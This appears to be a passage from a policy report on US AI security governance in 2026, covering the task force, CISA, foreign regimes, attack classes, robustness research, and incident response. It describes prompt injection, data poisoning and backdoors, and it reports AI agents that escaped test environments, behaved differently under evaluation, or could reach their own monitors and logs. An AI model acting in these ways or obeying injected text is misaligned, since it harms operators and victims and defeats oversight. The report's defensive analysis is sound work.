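Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" on 4 October, a few days after meeting the companies' leaders. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it with the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection and competition regulator (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). Clayton also took over the White House's wider work on AI. *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* (DiMolfetta, 2026) notes that this will involve an intelligence chief in domestic technology and economic policy.

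The task force's announced job is to "coordinate the federal government's engagement" with operators of critical infrastructure, AI companies and civil society groups, a mandate to convene people that differs from authority to direct a response. Its members adopted a charter at their first official meeting on 15 October, which began a 120-day period, ending in mid-February 2027, for answering some difficult policy questions. They also commissioned a report from the President's Council of Advisers on Science and Technology (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). The report will assess three areas of risk: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and other uses with both civilian and military value, and the control and accountability of models.

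On 12 November, Trump's AI task force discussed AI-powered cyberattacks and how to encourage infrastructure operators to describe attacks without fear of legal consequences, according to The Express Tribune's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026). But the law that underpins such information sharing was due to expire in December (Constantin, *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting*, 2026).

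There is a reasonable case for Clayton as coordinator. Some of the most important evidence about AI attacks is secret, and an intelligence director can see it and convene the agencies that hold it. But water companies and hospitals have little experience working with the intelligence director's office, and some will hesitate to give it their network records.

### CISA's absence from the force and its loss of staff

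CISA has worked with infrastructure operators for years, so its absence from the White House AI task force drew attention immediately. The day after the announcement, Geller (2026) reported in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* that CISA had no visible role in the project. A month later, the agency was still absent from public discussion of the task force. In *As the White House touts its AI task force*, Geller (2026) cited experts who said the group could struggle to work with infrastructure operators without CISA.

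CISA has shrunk under the Trump administration, losing more than a thousand staff, including key experts in AI security, Cybersecurity Dive reported after the June executive order. By May 2026 it had still not replaced the chief AI officer who left in 2025. It was also not among the agencies with initial access to Mythos, Anthropic's model for finding unknown software flaws, according to Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026). Senator Gary Peters, the senior Democrat on the Senate's homeland security committee, said that "starving CISA" put national defence at risk. In June, White House officials considered letting CISA use Mythos to scan federal networks, according to Kelley's *White House discussions are weighing giving CISA Mythos access* (2026).

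Andersen, by then CISA's acting director, insisted that the agency was ready to take a leading part in the White House's AI security work. It had also begun hiring to rebuild its workforce. But he was responding to questions about the June order, months before the force existed, so his claim does not answer the criticism that CISA has no seat on the force.

Head count is an imperfect measure of what an agency can do. An industry source told Axios that many of CISA's remaining staff, including Andersen, were experienced, but that after the cuts companies found it harder to know whom at the agency to send threat intelligence to. For incident response, that may matter more than the number of staff, because a utility under attack needs a working phone number and a person it already trusts.

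CISA is still working on AI. It joined NIST and the NSA in issuing the October practices on control incidents, and it has published guidance on containing intrusions by AI agents. The evidence supports a narrower complaint than some headlines suggest. CISA still does much of the practical work, but it has less capacity than before and no visible place in the body that coordinates that work.

### Proposals to reassign the work

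Senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, set out a different arrangement in a 13 October letter to Clayton and the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios. They cited several incidents in which AI agents had left test environments and entered real organisations' systems, and reports that many more incidents had gone unnoticed for months.

In Johnson's account, the senators' plan defines roles more specifically than the force's mandate does. CAISSI would lead the writing of measurable standards for advanced AI, including standards for securing the places where companies train, test and use it. CAISSI, the national laboratories and the Department of Energy would become federal sites for testing AI for dangerous abilities, such as escaping a test environment. Universities and qualified private evaluators would also test models. The NSA, the military's research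 agency DARPA and the National Science Foundation would help develop standards and test facilities for defensive AI. The senators also wanted NIST and CAISSI to hire more people who understand AI and national security.

The proposal would add testers whom the companies don't choose, which would directly address Painter's problem. But it is mostly about checking models before an incident, and much less about who takes charge afterwards.

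An August 2026 report recommended that the US government designate AI as a critical infrastructure sector, with CISA as its lead agency. The US already recognises 16 such sectors, each with a federal agency as its main partner. Johnson (2026), in *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector*, explains that designation would give AI companies access to federal services and tools, and that the proposal covers both models and data centres. CISA would gain a clear role, but also a large new duty while it is short of staff.

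Someone also needs to investigate what went wrong after an incident. The Cyber Safety Review Board used to do this for major hacks, with members from CISA, the FBI and private companies. DHS dismissed the members of the board and of all its other advisory panels in January 2025, although they could reapply, according to The Record's *Trump administration dismisses members of all DHS advisory panels, including CSRB*. AI incidents strengthen the case for such a board because the developer holds most of the evidence and has the most to lose from publishing it, and an agency that led the response may have to account for its own mistakes.

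### How Britain, the EU, Japan and China divide the work

Britain assigns the testing of AI models and the handling of cyberattacks to different agencies. The AI Security Institute, part of the government's science and technology department, studies advanced models but does not regulate them. The National Cyber Security Centre, part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, helps organisations respond to serious attacks. Under the Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018, each essential sector has its own regulator, such as Ofcom for digital infrastructure. The government's voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) divides duties, including incident planning, among an AI system's developers, its operators and those who control its data.

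The European Union divides responsibility in a similar way but imposes legal duties. The AI Act of 2024 gives the European Commission, working through its AI Office, sole power to supervise providers of general-purpose models. National authorities oversee most other AI systems. Providers of the most capable models must manage serious risks, protect the models from attack and tell the AI Office about serious incidents. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A separate law, the NIS 2 Directive of 2022, covers network incidents and requires every member state to have its own response teams. If an AI agent entered a Dutch water company's network, the company would deal with Dutch authorities, while the agent's developer might have to answer to the Commission.

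Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025 created an AI Strategy Headquarters in the cabinet, which the prime minister chairs and all ministers join. The government can investigate harmful uses of AI and advise the companies involved, but the law contains no fines, so the government relies on AI developers to cooperate. Cybersecurity has a separate headquarters and stricter rules. Laws passed in May 2025 require operators of essential infrastructure, such as power companies, to report attacks, and let the police and the armed forces disable an attacker's servers under defined conditions.

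In China, many government bodies share responsibility, and companies have little choice about taking part. The Cyberspace Administration of China and six other government bodies issued the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* in 2023. Under these rules, a company that offers a generative AI service to the public must stop the output, correct the model and report the matter when it discovers that its model has produced illegal content. For critical infrastructure, regulations from 2021 give overall coordination to the Cyberspace Administration and supervision to the Ministry of Public Security, with a separate regulator for each industry. The generative AI rules largely cover unlawful content, so they are a poor guide to how China would handle an AI agent that escaped its operator's control.

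Like the United States, each of these governments assigns the oversight of AI models and the response to network attacks to different agencies. The United States differs more in choosing an intelligence chief as AI coordinator and in relying on a presidential accord for developers' duties, where the EU and China rely on law.

### One lead agency or several

The main argument for one lead agency is speed, because a victim makes one call and one official can order the other agencies to act. Congress can also hold that agency responsible for failures. Cilluffo and Sellers (2026), in *The president has called for AI leadership. Here's the mission*, want clear federal accountability for this reason, as part of a national compact on AI that would also protect infrastructure from autonomous systems.

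Those who favour several agencies can point to the range of knowledge required. An AI failure in a hospital requires people who understand medicine, and a stolen model may require counter-intelligence officers. CISA's experts know networks better than they know how training shapes a model's behaviour, and roughly the reverse is true at CAISI. Giving one agency the whole task also means that a single round of cuts can damage all of it, a risk that CISA's recent history illustrates.

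Much of the disagreement goes away once "lead" is defined precisely. A victim needs one point of contact, which does not have to command everyone else or have every skill. CISA is the obvious choice for infrastructure operators because they already deal with it, and CAISSI is a natural choice for developers, who already send it models to test. The US lacks a published rule for cases where an operator and a developer each report the same AI agent. The rule would have to specify who connects the two reports, who can ask the developer for a shutdown, and when the NSA or the FBI takes over. Clayton's force could write it before February, which would be a better use of a coordinating body than trying to run the response itself.

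### Voluntary or binding duties

Voluntary duties can be adopted faster than statutory ones. Six companies accepted the Accord's duties on a single day, while a statute can take years and may describe technology that no longer exists by the time it comes into force. Companies may also speak more freely when their admissions cannot be used as evidence against them. The force discussed the fear of such use in November.

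The case for binding duties starts with the conflict between safety and commercial interests. A developer that discovers a control incident the week before a product launch has strong reasons to call it minor, and under the Accord it would face embarrassment at worst. The Accord also covers only six companies, but not Amazon or Microsoft, which build large models of their own. Before the Accord existed, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) argued that the status quo was insufficient, with expertise in advanced AI concentrated in a few companies and the government trying to catch up. An agency that lacks this expertise cannot easily tell whether a company has kept a voluntary promise.

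The evidence from 2026 supports the case for binding rules on one point. If incidents can go unnoticed for months inside a well-funded developer, goodwill is not enough, because a company cannot report incidents it has not detected. Detecting them requires good monitoring, and a rival that spends less on monitoring will have fewer incidents to disclose and will look safer.

That is a reason to keep the list of legal duties short. Companies would have to keep usable records of what their AI agents do, maintain a contact who can stop the agents at any hour, and notify the people whose systems the agents enter. The methods can stay in voluntary guidance, which government agencies can revise every few months. Legal protection for honest reports would ease much of companies' fear of reporting incidents, provided it covered the report and did not excuse negligence that led to the incident.

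## Building AI systems that withstand attack

Records, emergency contacts and notices to victims help only after an AI system has gone wrong. Operators have strong reasons to stop an attack before then, because some damage is permanent. A thief who has copied a model keeps the copy whatever its owner does, and nobody can recover a case file once an agent has deleted the only version.

Corrupted training data is harder to repair than a flaw in ordinary software. An engineer can usually find the faulty lines of code and patch them, but bad training data slightly shifts millions or billions of numbers inside a model, so the owner may have to train it again from clean data. Developers will probably discover poisoned data only after training, "if at all", according to the UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025). By then the model may be running in hundreds of organisations.

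### The Action Plan's standard for high-stakes AI

In the Action Plan, the White House said that all safety-critical and homeland security applications of AI should involve "secure-by-design, robust, and resilient AI systems". Those systems should also be "instrumented to detect performance shifts" and able to warn of possible malicious activity, such as data poisoning.

An airport might use AI to look for knives in X-ray images of bags. Secure by design means that the supplier builds security in from the start, for example by deciding who may change the training images before it sells the first scanner. Robustness means that the model still finds the knife when a smuggler has packed the bag to evade detection. Resilience means that the airport keeps working when the model fails, perhaps by sending bags to human screeners while engineers restore an earlier version. The airport uses monitoring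 instruments to decide when to do this. If the share of bags that the model flags drops from 4% to 3% overnight, staff should receive an alert.

The standard is weak as policy. It appears in the explanatory text of the plan's section on critical infrastructure, and none of the three actions listed below that text requires anyone to meet it. The White House also did not define "safety-critical" or give a figure for how far performance may shift before someone must act. CyberScoop traced the approach to CISA's campaign for secure-by-design principles under the Biden administration. Some praised that campaign for getting companies to agree on shared principles, while others dismissed the commitments as a "pinky promise" in place of regulation.

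The White House asked operators for robust AI, but conceded elsewhere in the plan that the technology was not ready. Developers often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output, which makes advanced AI hard to use where lives are at stake. The plan therefore recommended a research programme under DARPA, with CAISI and the National Science Foundation, on adversarial robustness, control of AI systems, and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model). The White House also wanted the next national plan for AI research to prioritise these subjects.

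The plan also proposed a hackathon, an event at which many people work on the same problem at once. CAISI, the National Science Foundation, three government departments and academic partners would recruit testers from American universities to examine AI systems for transparency, effectiveness, control over their use, and security flaws. Outsiders often find flaws that a company's own testers no longer notice. But a hackathon lasts only days, and its findings apply to the version of the model tested.

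For defence and intelligence, the plan relied on the military's existing AI frameworks and on the planned assurance standard, which the intelligence agencies would issue under Intelligence Community Directive 505, their directive on AI. Assurance would require a record of which attacks testers tried, what access they had, how often they succeeded, and under what conditions the results stop applying. A supplier's claim that its model is robust provides no assurance by itself. The White House separately asked for technical standards for data centres that could resist "the most determined and capable nation-state actors". Such data centres would help to prevent the theft of a model, but they would not stop forged documents from distorting its output.

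### The main classes of attack

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) sets out NIST's taxonomy of attacks on AI. It separates predictive AI, which classifies or forecasts, from generative AI, which produces text, images or code and powers most AI agents. It sorts attacks by the stage at which the attacker strikes, the attacker's goal, and how much access and knowledge the attacker has. The goals include loss of availability, loss of integrity, and privacy compromises, which cover much of what security staff call confidentiality. For generative AI, it adds misuse, in which someone gets a model to do what its developer forbade.

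| Attack | Stage | What it breaks | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered inputs (evasion) | Use | Integrity | A car's camera takes a stop sign for a speed limit |
| Data poisoning | Training | Integrity or availability | A fraud detector learns to ignore one supplier |
| Prompt injection | Use | Integrity, availability or privacy; sometimes misuse | A web page causes a travel agent to leak a diary |
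| Model theft (extraction) | Use | Privacy | A rival reconstructs a model from its answers |

Altered inputs are the oldest of these problems. The attacker changes the model's inputs without changing the model itself. Vassilev and colleagues cite cases in which altered images made autonomous vehicles swerve into oncoming lanes, and others in which systems in high-security settings misidentified people wearing glasses. The stop sign example in the table comes from the same list.

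Ordinary quality checks catch only some forms of poisoning. If the attacker degrades the whole model, its accuracy falls and the developer will probably notice. Targeted poisoning affects only a few chosen cases, so a fraud detector that is wrong about one supplier in 10,000 will still score very well on a standard test. A backdoor can also pass such a test because it has no effect until a particular signal appears in the model's input.

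Prompt injection works because language models receive instructions and information through the same channel, as text. A person reading a letter knows that a sentence in it is not an order from their boss, but a model has to infer this and sometimes gets it wrong. In direct prompt injection, the attacker types instructions to the model. In indirect prompt injection, which compromised the ministry's travel-booking agent, the attacker plants text for an agent to read later.

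Vassilev and colleagues list model extraction among privacy attacks on predictive AI. In this attack, the attacker learns about a model's inner workings from the answers it gives to the public. Stealing the model's files from a server gives the attacker a better copy, and ordinary security measures defend against such theft. In both cases, the attacker can then study the copy in private to prepare attacks on the original.

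Vassilev and colleagues exclude from their taxonomy inaccuracy and other design flaws that do harm without an attacker, so an AI system could resist every attack they list and still give a patient the wrong dose. They also do not recommend how much risk an organisation should accept, because that depends on how the system is used.

### The mathematics of robustness

Ordinary training looks for the settings that make a model's errors as small as possible on typical examples. Robust training looks for the settings that make its errors as small as possible after an attacker has done their worst to every example. In symbols:

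> min over θ of E[ max over δ of L(f(x + δ), y) ]

For the airport scanner, x is an X-ray image, stored as a long list of brightness values, and y is the right answer, such as "knife". f is the model, and θ (theta) stands for all its adjustable numbers. δ (delta) is the attacker's change to the image, which must come from a set of changes the designers have decided to guard against. L, the loss, measures how wrong the model's answer is.

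The inner part of the formula finds, for each image, the change that makes the model most wrong. E averages those worst cases over all images, and the outer part adjusts θ to make that average as low as possible. Aleksander Madry and colleagues at MIT made this formulation standard in 2017.

Two hypothetical models illustrate the formula's trade-off. Model A has an average loss of 0.1 on untouched bags and 2.0 on bags that an attacker has altered as cleverly as possible. Model B's losses are 0.3 and 0.6. Robust training selects B, where ordinary training would select A, so the airport is better protected against attack but makes more mistakes on honest passengers' luggage.

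The method has two weak points. Developers usually cannot identify the most harmful permitted change, so they search for a very harmful one and hope that no other is much worse. An attacker who searches better may find a worse one. Developers also have to choose the set of permitted changes in advance, and an attacker can use changes outside that set.

A second method, randomised smoothing, gives an actual guarantee. The scanner makes many copies of the image, adds random noise to each, classifies them all and takes the most common answer. Call the strength of the noise σ (sigma) and the probability of the winning answer p. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved in 2019 that no change smaller than a certain size, the certified radius, can alter the winner:

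> radius = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution, which turns a probability into a number of standard deviations. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28, so the radius is about 0.64. If the noisy copies agreed 99% of the time, the radius would rise to about 1.16. At 50% it would be zero. Stronger noise also raises the radius for a given p, but it obscures the image, so p tends to fall. In practice the scanner estimates p from a sample, so the guarantee holds with high confidence rather than certainty.

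A guarantee with a radius of 0.64 covers faint tampering but not a well-placed sticker. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to every brightness value. A colour image 224 pixels square has 150,528 such values. If each runs from 0 to 1, an attacker who spreads the change evenly must alter each one by less than 0.002 to stay within the radius. A sticker that covers 1% of the image and shifts the values beneath it by 0.5 produces a change of about 19, some 30 times the radius.

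It also works poorly for language. Images have a natural measure of distance, but in text a tiny edit, such as adding "not" to a sentence, can reverse the meaning. Designers of agents that read email mostly have defences that haven't been proven to work, so they have to measure how often those defences fail.

### How defences hold against adaptive attackers

A defence that rarely fails protects less than it seems to when an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, the chance that 100 attempts all fail is 0.99^100, or about 37%, so the attacker has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Cutting the success rate to one in 1,000 lowers that chance to under 10%, but it rises to 63% again if the attacker makes 1,000 attempts.

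*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks (attempts by a user to get past a model's restrictions) and prompt injection. Most of the defences were originally reported to stop nearly all attacks, but most failed more than 90% of the time against adaptive attackers, who knew how each defence worked and adjusted to it. The earlier tests had often relied on fixed sets of old attacks, which the defences' designers could already have seen.

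Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers generous computing power because they wanted to know whether each defence worked, not how much effort it took to break. They also warn against comparing attack success rates between defences, because the test conditions differed. Neither caveat makes the defences' original results more reliable, so a supplier that quotes a near-zero rate from a fixed test has given very little evidence that its system can withstand attack.

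*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment on models that people were using at the time. In a public competition run by the security company Gray Swan, 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios. The scenarios covered agents that use software tools, write code or operate a computer through its screen. To succeed, an attack generally had to make the agent take a harmful action and leave no sign of it in the agent's final reply to the user.

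Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In all, 8,648 attacks succeeded, about 3% of the total. More capable models were only slightly more robust, so a buyer cannot assume that the most capable model is the safest. Some attack strategies also worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against several companies' models, so changing supplier may not remove the weakness.

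These rates are far lower than those of Nasr and colleagues, but the two studies count different things. Dziemian and colleagues count single attempts by people of mixed skill, while Nasr and colleagues let attackers keep refining an attack on the same target. If each attempt has a 0.5% chance of success, an attacker has a 39% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent attempts, and a more than 99% chance in 1,000.

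Real attempts are not independent. People improve by learning from their failures, and some combinations of model and scenario were never broken. Successes rose roughly in line with attempts throughout the competition, so the participants were not running out of ideas.

Dziemian and colleagues describe their results as an upper bound on how vulnerable an agent is within a single turn, because participants could see the agent's earlier conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for. Most real attackers know less. But the concealment rule makes the results understate vulnerability, because in most scenarios an attack that did the damage but left a visible clue did not count, even though the victim would have been no better off.

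The competition took place in late 2025, and developers have since released newer models. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Gray Swan has run the competition repeatedly in 2026, most recently in August, with scenarios built around irreversible harm such as data destruction and unwanted payments. Repeating the test with new attackers is the right response to the problem Nasr and colleagues identified, because any fixed set of attacks goes out of date.

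### Secure development step by step

Governments have published several guides to building AI securely, and much of their advice overlaps. In July 2024, NIST published Special Publication 800-218A, which supplements its secure software framework with practices for foundation models, the large models that companies adapt to many tasks. The publication focuses on how developers build a model and leaves its daily operation to other guidance.

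The British code followed in January 2025. It has 13 principles covering five phases, from design to disposal, and 80% of respondents to a public consultation endorsed the plan behind it. The code is voluntary, so its "shall" provisions apply only to developers who choose to follow it.

Britain meant the code to become an international standard, and this has largely happened. In April 2025, the European standards body ETSI published a technical specification, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (ETSI, 2025). On 14 January 2026, it announced a full European standard, EN 304 223, again with 13 principles and five phases (ETSI, 2026). The standard covers AI systems that use deep neural networks, including generative AI, if they are intended for real use. It draws on the British code and on earlier guidelines from the British and American cyber agencies, according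 to techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*.

The newest guide, the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), sorts the risks of AI agents into five classes: excessive privileges, poor design and configuration, unexpected behaviour, the structure of connected agents, and unclear accountability. CISA (2026) and the NSA released it on 1 May 2026 with the cyber agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The agencies advise treating AI security as part of ordinary cybersecurity rather than as a separate discipline.

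Securing an AI system starts with its data. Under the British code, developers should record at least the source of public training data, such as the web address, and the date and time they collected it. A developer who hears that someone tampered with a public dataset in March can then check whether its own copy dates from February or April, although the record alone does not show whether the data is poisoned. NIST's practices also include checking the data's integrity before training, when a bad file is still very easy to discard.

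Few organisations build a whole AI system themselves, so the supply chain also needs protection. The British code requires developers to publish a cryptographic hash for each model component they pass on. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. Customers can use it to check that they received what the developer sent, but a model that was poisoned before release will still have a valid hash. The code therefore requires customers to rerun evaluations on models they intend to use, and to justify in writing any decision to use a poorly documented one.

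Agents add more suppliers because they use outside tools while they work. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend keeping a list of approved tools and versions. They also recommend plain, standard descriptions of each tool, because agents tend to choose tools with more persuasive descriptions. The Action Plan assigned CAISI to look for backdoors in adversaries' AI that might be in use in American infrastructure.

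Good design prevents the most harm by limiting what an AI system can access. The agencies describe an organisation whose AI purchasing agent can reach its financial systems, email and contracts. Nobody has reviewed these permissions since the agent was deployed. An attacker compromises one minor tool that the agent uses and can then do everything the agent can, including approve payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent made every change.

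To prevent this, the agencies would give each agent its own identity and only the permissions its task needs. Its passwords would expire when the job ends, and a central system would check its authority at every request, not just at start-up. The agent could not raise its own privileges or write to its own logs. The British code also includes the principle of minimal permissions, and says developers should limit attacks through their public interfaces, for instance by capping how often a customer can query a model. At a 1% success rate, an attacker who gets ten tries succeeds less than 10% of the time. A cap does much less against someone who sends one malicious email to each of 100 companies.

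Under the British code, developers test a system before releasing it and operators test it before switching it on. Both should use independent testers with relevant skills. A major update counts as a new model and needs to be tested again. Given the results of Nasr and colleagues, buyers should also require testers to know how the defences work and to have time to adapt their attacks to them.

Agents are harder to test than other models. The six agencies warn that agents may behave differently during an evaluation, and that small changes in wording can alter the results. They describe reliable validation of agent security as "nearly impossible" where these problems remain. They recommend widening an agent's access in stages that can be reversed. The purchasing agent, for example, might only draft orders for the first month, then place orders under £100, and lose that permission if it makes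 a mistake.

Under the British code, operators should analyse a system's logs after release for sudden or gradual changes in its behaviour. An airport that scans 10,000 bags a day and normally flags 4% should expect about 400 alarms, give or take 20 or so. A day with 300 is far outside normal variation and should be reported. But if an attacker, or a change in what passengers pack, lowers the count by two a day, it will reach 300 after 50 days without any day looking odd against the one before. The airport therefore has to compare each day's count with a fixed baseline as well as with the previous day's. These comparisons can reveal a change but not its cause, which has to be found during incident response.

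### Robustness as a demand nobody can meet

The British code requires developers and operators to ensure that AI systems can "withstand adversarial AI attacks". The Action Plan calls for robust AI wherever lives are at stake. Yet adaptive attackers defeated most of the defences that Nasr and colleagues tested, and attacks succeeded against all 13 models in the competition. A critic can fairly object that governments are demanding something nobody knows how to make. Honest suppliers would then have to decline the contract, leaving it to less honest ones who would quote a near-zero attack success rate from a fixed test.

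The British government partly concedes this in a later provision of the same code, where it accepts that AI systems will carry a higher level of risk even after the operator has applied every control. Developers must tell operators about any threat they cannot resolve, and operators must tell users.

Supporters of the requirement answer that it applies to the whole system, not just the model. Engineers do not expect any single part to be perfect, so they add layers. If an injected instruction fools an agent once in 100 tries, a separate filter misses one in ten of those, and a human approver misses one in 20 of what remains, the attacker succeeds once in 20,000 tries. Over 100 tries, the chance of at least one successful attack falls from 63% without the filter and approver to about 0.5% with them.

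That arithmetic holds only if the layers fail independently, which is doubtful when one language model checks another, because wording that gets past the agent may well get past the filter too. If the filter misses eight in ten of the attacks that get past the agent, the risk over 100 tries rises to about 4%. This is still far below 63%, but Nasr and colleagues attacked each defence separately, so their results do not show how well a combination would hold.

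Some layers of defence do not depend on human or model judgement. An agent without access to the payment system cannot make a payment, even if an attacker has completely fooled it. Such limits are the strongest argument for layered defence, and organisations can impose them without waiting for advances in robustness research.

The competition exposed a gap in these measures, though. Dziemian and colleagues chose harmful actions close to the agent's normal work. In one scenario, an assistant that was sorting email marked a message about a contract deadline as read and left it out of its summary. Sorting email was the assistant's job, so no sensible limit on its permissions would have blocked the action. The summary looked fine, so human approval would have helped only if the user had seen the action itself. The agencies want approval before high-impact actions, and they want designers or operators,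 not the agent, to decide which actions need it, but few people would think to include marking an email as read.

Layers therefore make up for a weak model well when the dangerous actions are few, distinct from the routine ones, and reversible. They work badly when the model's ordinary output can itself be dangerous, as with the airport scanner, where a wrong "no knife" does immediate harm. In such cases the operator should either add a second check that fails in different ways, such as a human screener or a different kind of sensor, or not rely on the model at all.

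The six agencies similarly advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly, and to put resilience, reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency until standards mature. This advice is in tension with other US policy. The Action Plan calls for a "try-first" culture in American industry and names healthcare among the sectors that adopt AI too slowly, and Trump's June memorandum told the defence and intelligence agencies to adopt the newest models quickly. A hospital that follows both the agencies' advice and the Action Plan could try agents for appointment reminders but not for prescriptions.

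The objection is valid for the word "robust" when it stands alone in a contract or plan, because nobody can test it. A supplier can meet a narrower requirement, and a buyer can check it. Under this requirement, a tester who knows the defences and has a stated level of access and number of attempts must succeed no more than a stated number of times, and even a successful attack must not be able to reach anything outside a written list.

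## Preparing for, containing and recovering from an incident

An attacker may get past the limits a utility has set on what its AI system can reach, or the system may fail without an attack. Staff then need a plan they agreed on beforehand. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) offers one for AI developers. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, calls it the federal government's most detailed cybersecurity guidance on AI test environments. The first seven of the guidance's ten practices run from preparation to the decision to switch an agent back on, and the last three cover notifying victims, the government and the public.

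The agencies wrote mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision, but they say the practices may also suit organisations that use such agents. In its announcement, the NSA (2026) urged every organisation that uses super intelligence to adopt them. A water company with a forecasting model can follow much of the advice, but unlike a developer, it cannot pause its service while engineers investigate.

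### Preparing (practices 1 and 2)

NIST, NSA and CISA tell developers to assume that AI agents will frequently find and exploit flaws and badly configured systems. Ordinary security plans, by contrast, assume that software a company chooses to run will not search its network for weaknesses. An agent that is stuck on a task may find an old password in a shared folder and try it within the hour, while a human intruder might miss it for years.

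Practice 1 is mostly established controls, such as minimal permissions, applied more strictly. An agent's network traffic should pass through a monitored gateway, with a strict list of permitted destinations where possible. The agencies also recommend single-use infrastructure, which a developer discards after a task so that one agent cannot leave notes for another. Developers should block any way for an agent to copy its model or run it unmonitored.

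Agents should also receive clear instructions about the scope and restrictions of their task. Investigators may later need a written scope to tell whether an agent exceeded it. But the Australian Signals Directorate's *Securing AI testing environments* (2026) warns against relying solely on prompts or on a model's built-in safeguards, which testers sometimes switch off to see everything the model can do.

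The agencies want each developer to write a control policy that matches defined scenarios to responses, and to build systems that enforce it automatically. Staff would choose the responses weeks before an incident, when they are not under pressure. For example, an agent that tried to contact an unlisted address might immediately lose its network connection, and a second attempt might end the test.

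Practice 2 prepares people to respond to incidents. It includes setting severity criteria, running drills, working with independent auditors and opening a channel for outsiders to report incidents. Many companies already accept reports of flaws in their products. An AI developer must also be ready for a stranger to call and say that one of its agents is inside a hospital's network, and whoever answers must know whom to contact, even at night.

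Organisations that use AI also need to prepare for incidents themselves. *Incident Response Preparation for AI Systems* (Saul, 2026) draws on the work of the Amazon Web Services team that helps customers respond to security incidents. Saul attributes fast responses to better preparation in three areas (machine accounts, records and containment decisions), not to more tools or bigger teams. Saul bases this claim on the team's experience and gives no figures for it.

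Machine accounts are the least familiar of these. An AI system acquires service accounts, keys and access tokens that often never appear in responders' asset lists. Saul recommends recording what each one can access, which business function depends on it, which person owns it and how to revoke it. The water utility's forecasting model might use one password to read the meter database and another to send schedules to the pumps. An analyst who revokes the second without knowing its purpose could stop the pumps.

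Organisations also need to decide in advance who may act without asking for approval. In 2025, criminal intruders took an average of 29 minutes to move beyond the first system they reached, according to one security firm's figures cited in the FBI's *Decide Before the Warning Arrives*. If a utility needs an hour to find a director with authority to disconnect a system, an intruder moving at that speed will already have reached another one. The FBI recommends deciding beforehand which protections work automatically, who can act at once and which decisions stay with the person responsible for the service.

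### Detecting (practices 3 and 4)

Practice 3 is to monitor for unexpected activity. In an ordinary intrusion, analysts can look for things that no authorised user would do, but an AI system can do harm through actions it is authorised to take. The forecasting model normally sends schedules to the pumps, and a poisoned version sends them in the same format, at the same time of night, from the same account. Staff have to compare the forecasts with actual water use to notice the difference.

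The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), a project of the standards body OASIS, published its *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* in 2025. The framework recommends monitoring a model's performance, safety and fairness as well as its security, and collecting reports from staff, complaints from users and alerts from suppliers. Complaints are useful because dashboards usually show averages, and people affected by a model's mistakes may notice a local fault long before it shifts the average.

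Practice 4 is to validate and secure the monitors. If a monitor has raised no alarm for a month, either nothing happened or the monitor stopped working. Staff can find out which by staging a harmless rule breach and timing how long the alarm takes. They also need to prevent the monitored agent from accessing the monitor or its logs.

### Keeping records of behaviour that may not repeat (practice 5)

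Investigators of an ordinary cyberattack can often run the malicious program in a laboratory and watch it do the same thing again. But an AI agent may take different steps each time it receives the same task, because the language model behind it usually picks words partly by chance. Small early differences can lead to quite different actions.

Suppose an agent oversteps its limits in one run out of 200. If investigators repeat the task 50 times, they have a 78% chance of seeing nothing wrong. They would need about 600 runs for a 95% chance of seeing the problem at least once. A failed attempt to reproduce an incident is therefore weak evidence that it was a fluke, and the original records may be the only good account of what happened.

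According to Saul, customers often lack records of prompts and answers, a history of model versions, access to training data, traces of agents' decisions, and measures of how far a model's performance has drifted. Nobody can create these records after the event. An investigator would also want the model's exact settings, the permissions the agent held at the time of the incident, and copies of the web pages and documents it read, because their owners may have changed them since. Asking the agent why it acted is a poor substitute, because its answer is newly generated text that may not match the cause.

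Saul advises organisations to keep logs for at least as long as they typically take to detect an incident. A company that takes 45 days on average and deletes its logs after 45 days will have no logs from the start of the many incidents that take longer to detect. But the logs can contain customers' medical questions or staff emails, so keeping them longer gives the company more sensitive data to protect.

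### Containing (practice 6)

Practice 6 is to mitigate and shut down undesired activity. Johnson reports that the agencies want companies to have "shut down policies" that govern when a model or test should go offline. For an organisation that depends on an AI system, turning everything off is often a bad option, and the right choice depends on where the problem is.

| What to isolate | When it helps | What may go wrong |
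|---|---|---|
| Tool permissions | An agent is taking harmful actions | The agent leaves work half finished, such as an order without a payment |
| Prompts and incoming material | Hidden instructions keep arriving by email or web page | The filter also blocks genuine messages |
| Data | Someone is tampering with training data, stored documents or an agent's memory | Other services that use the same data stop |
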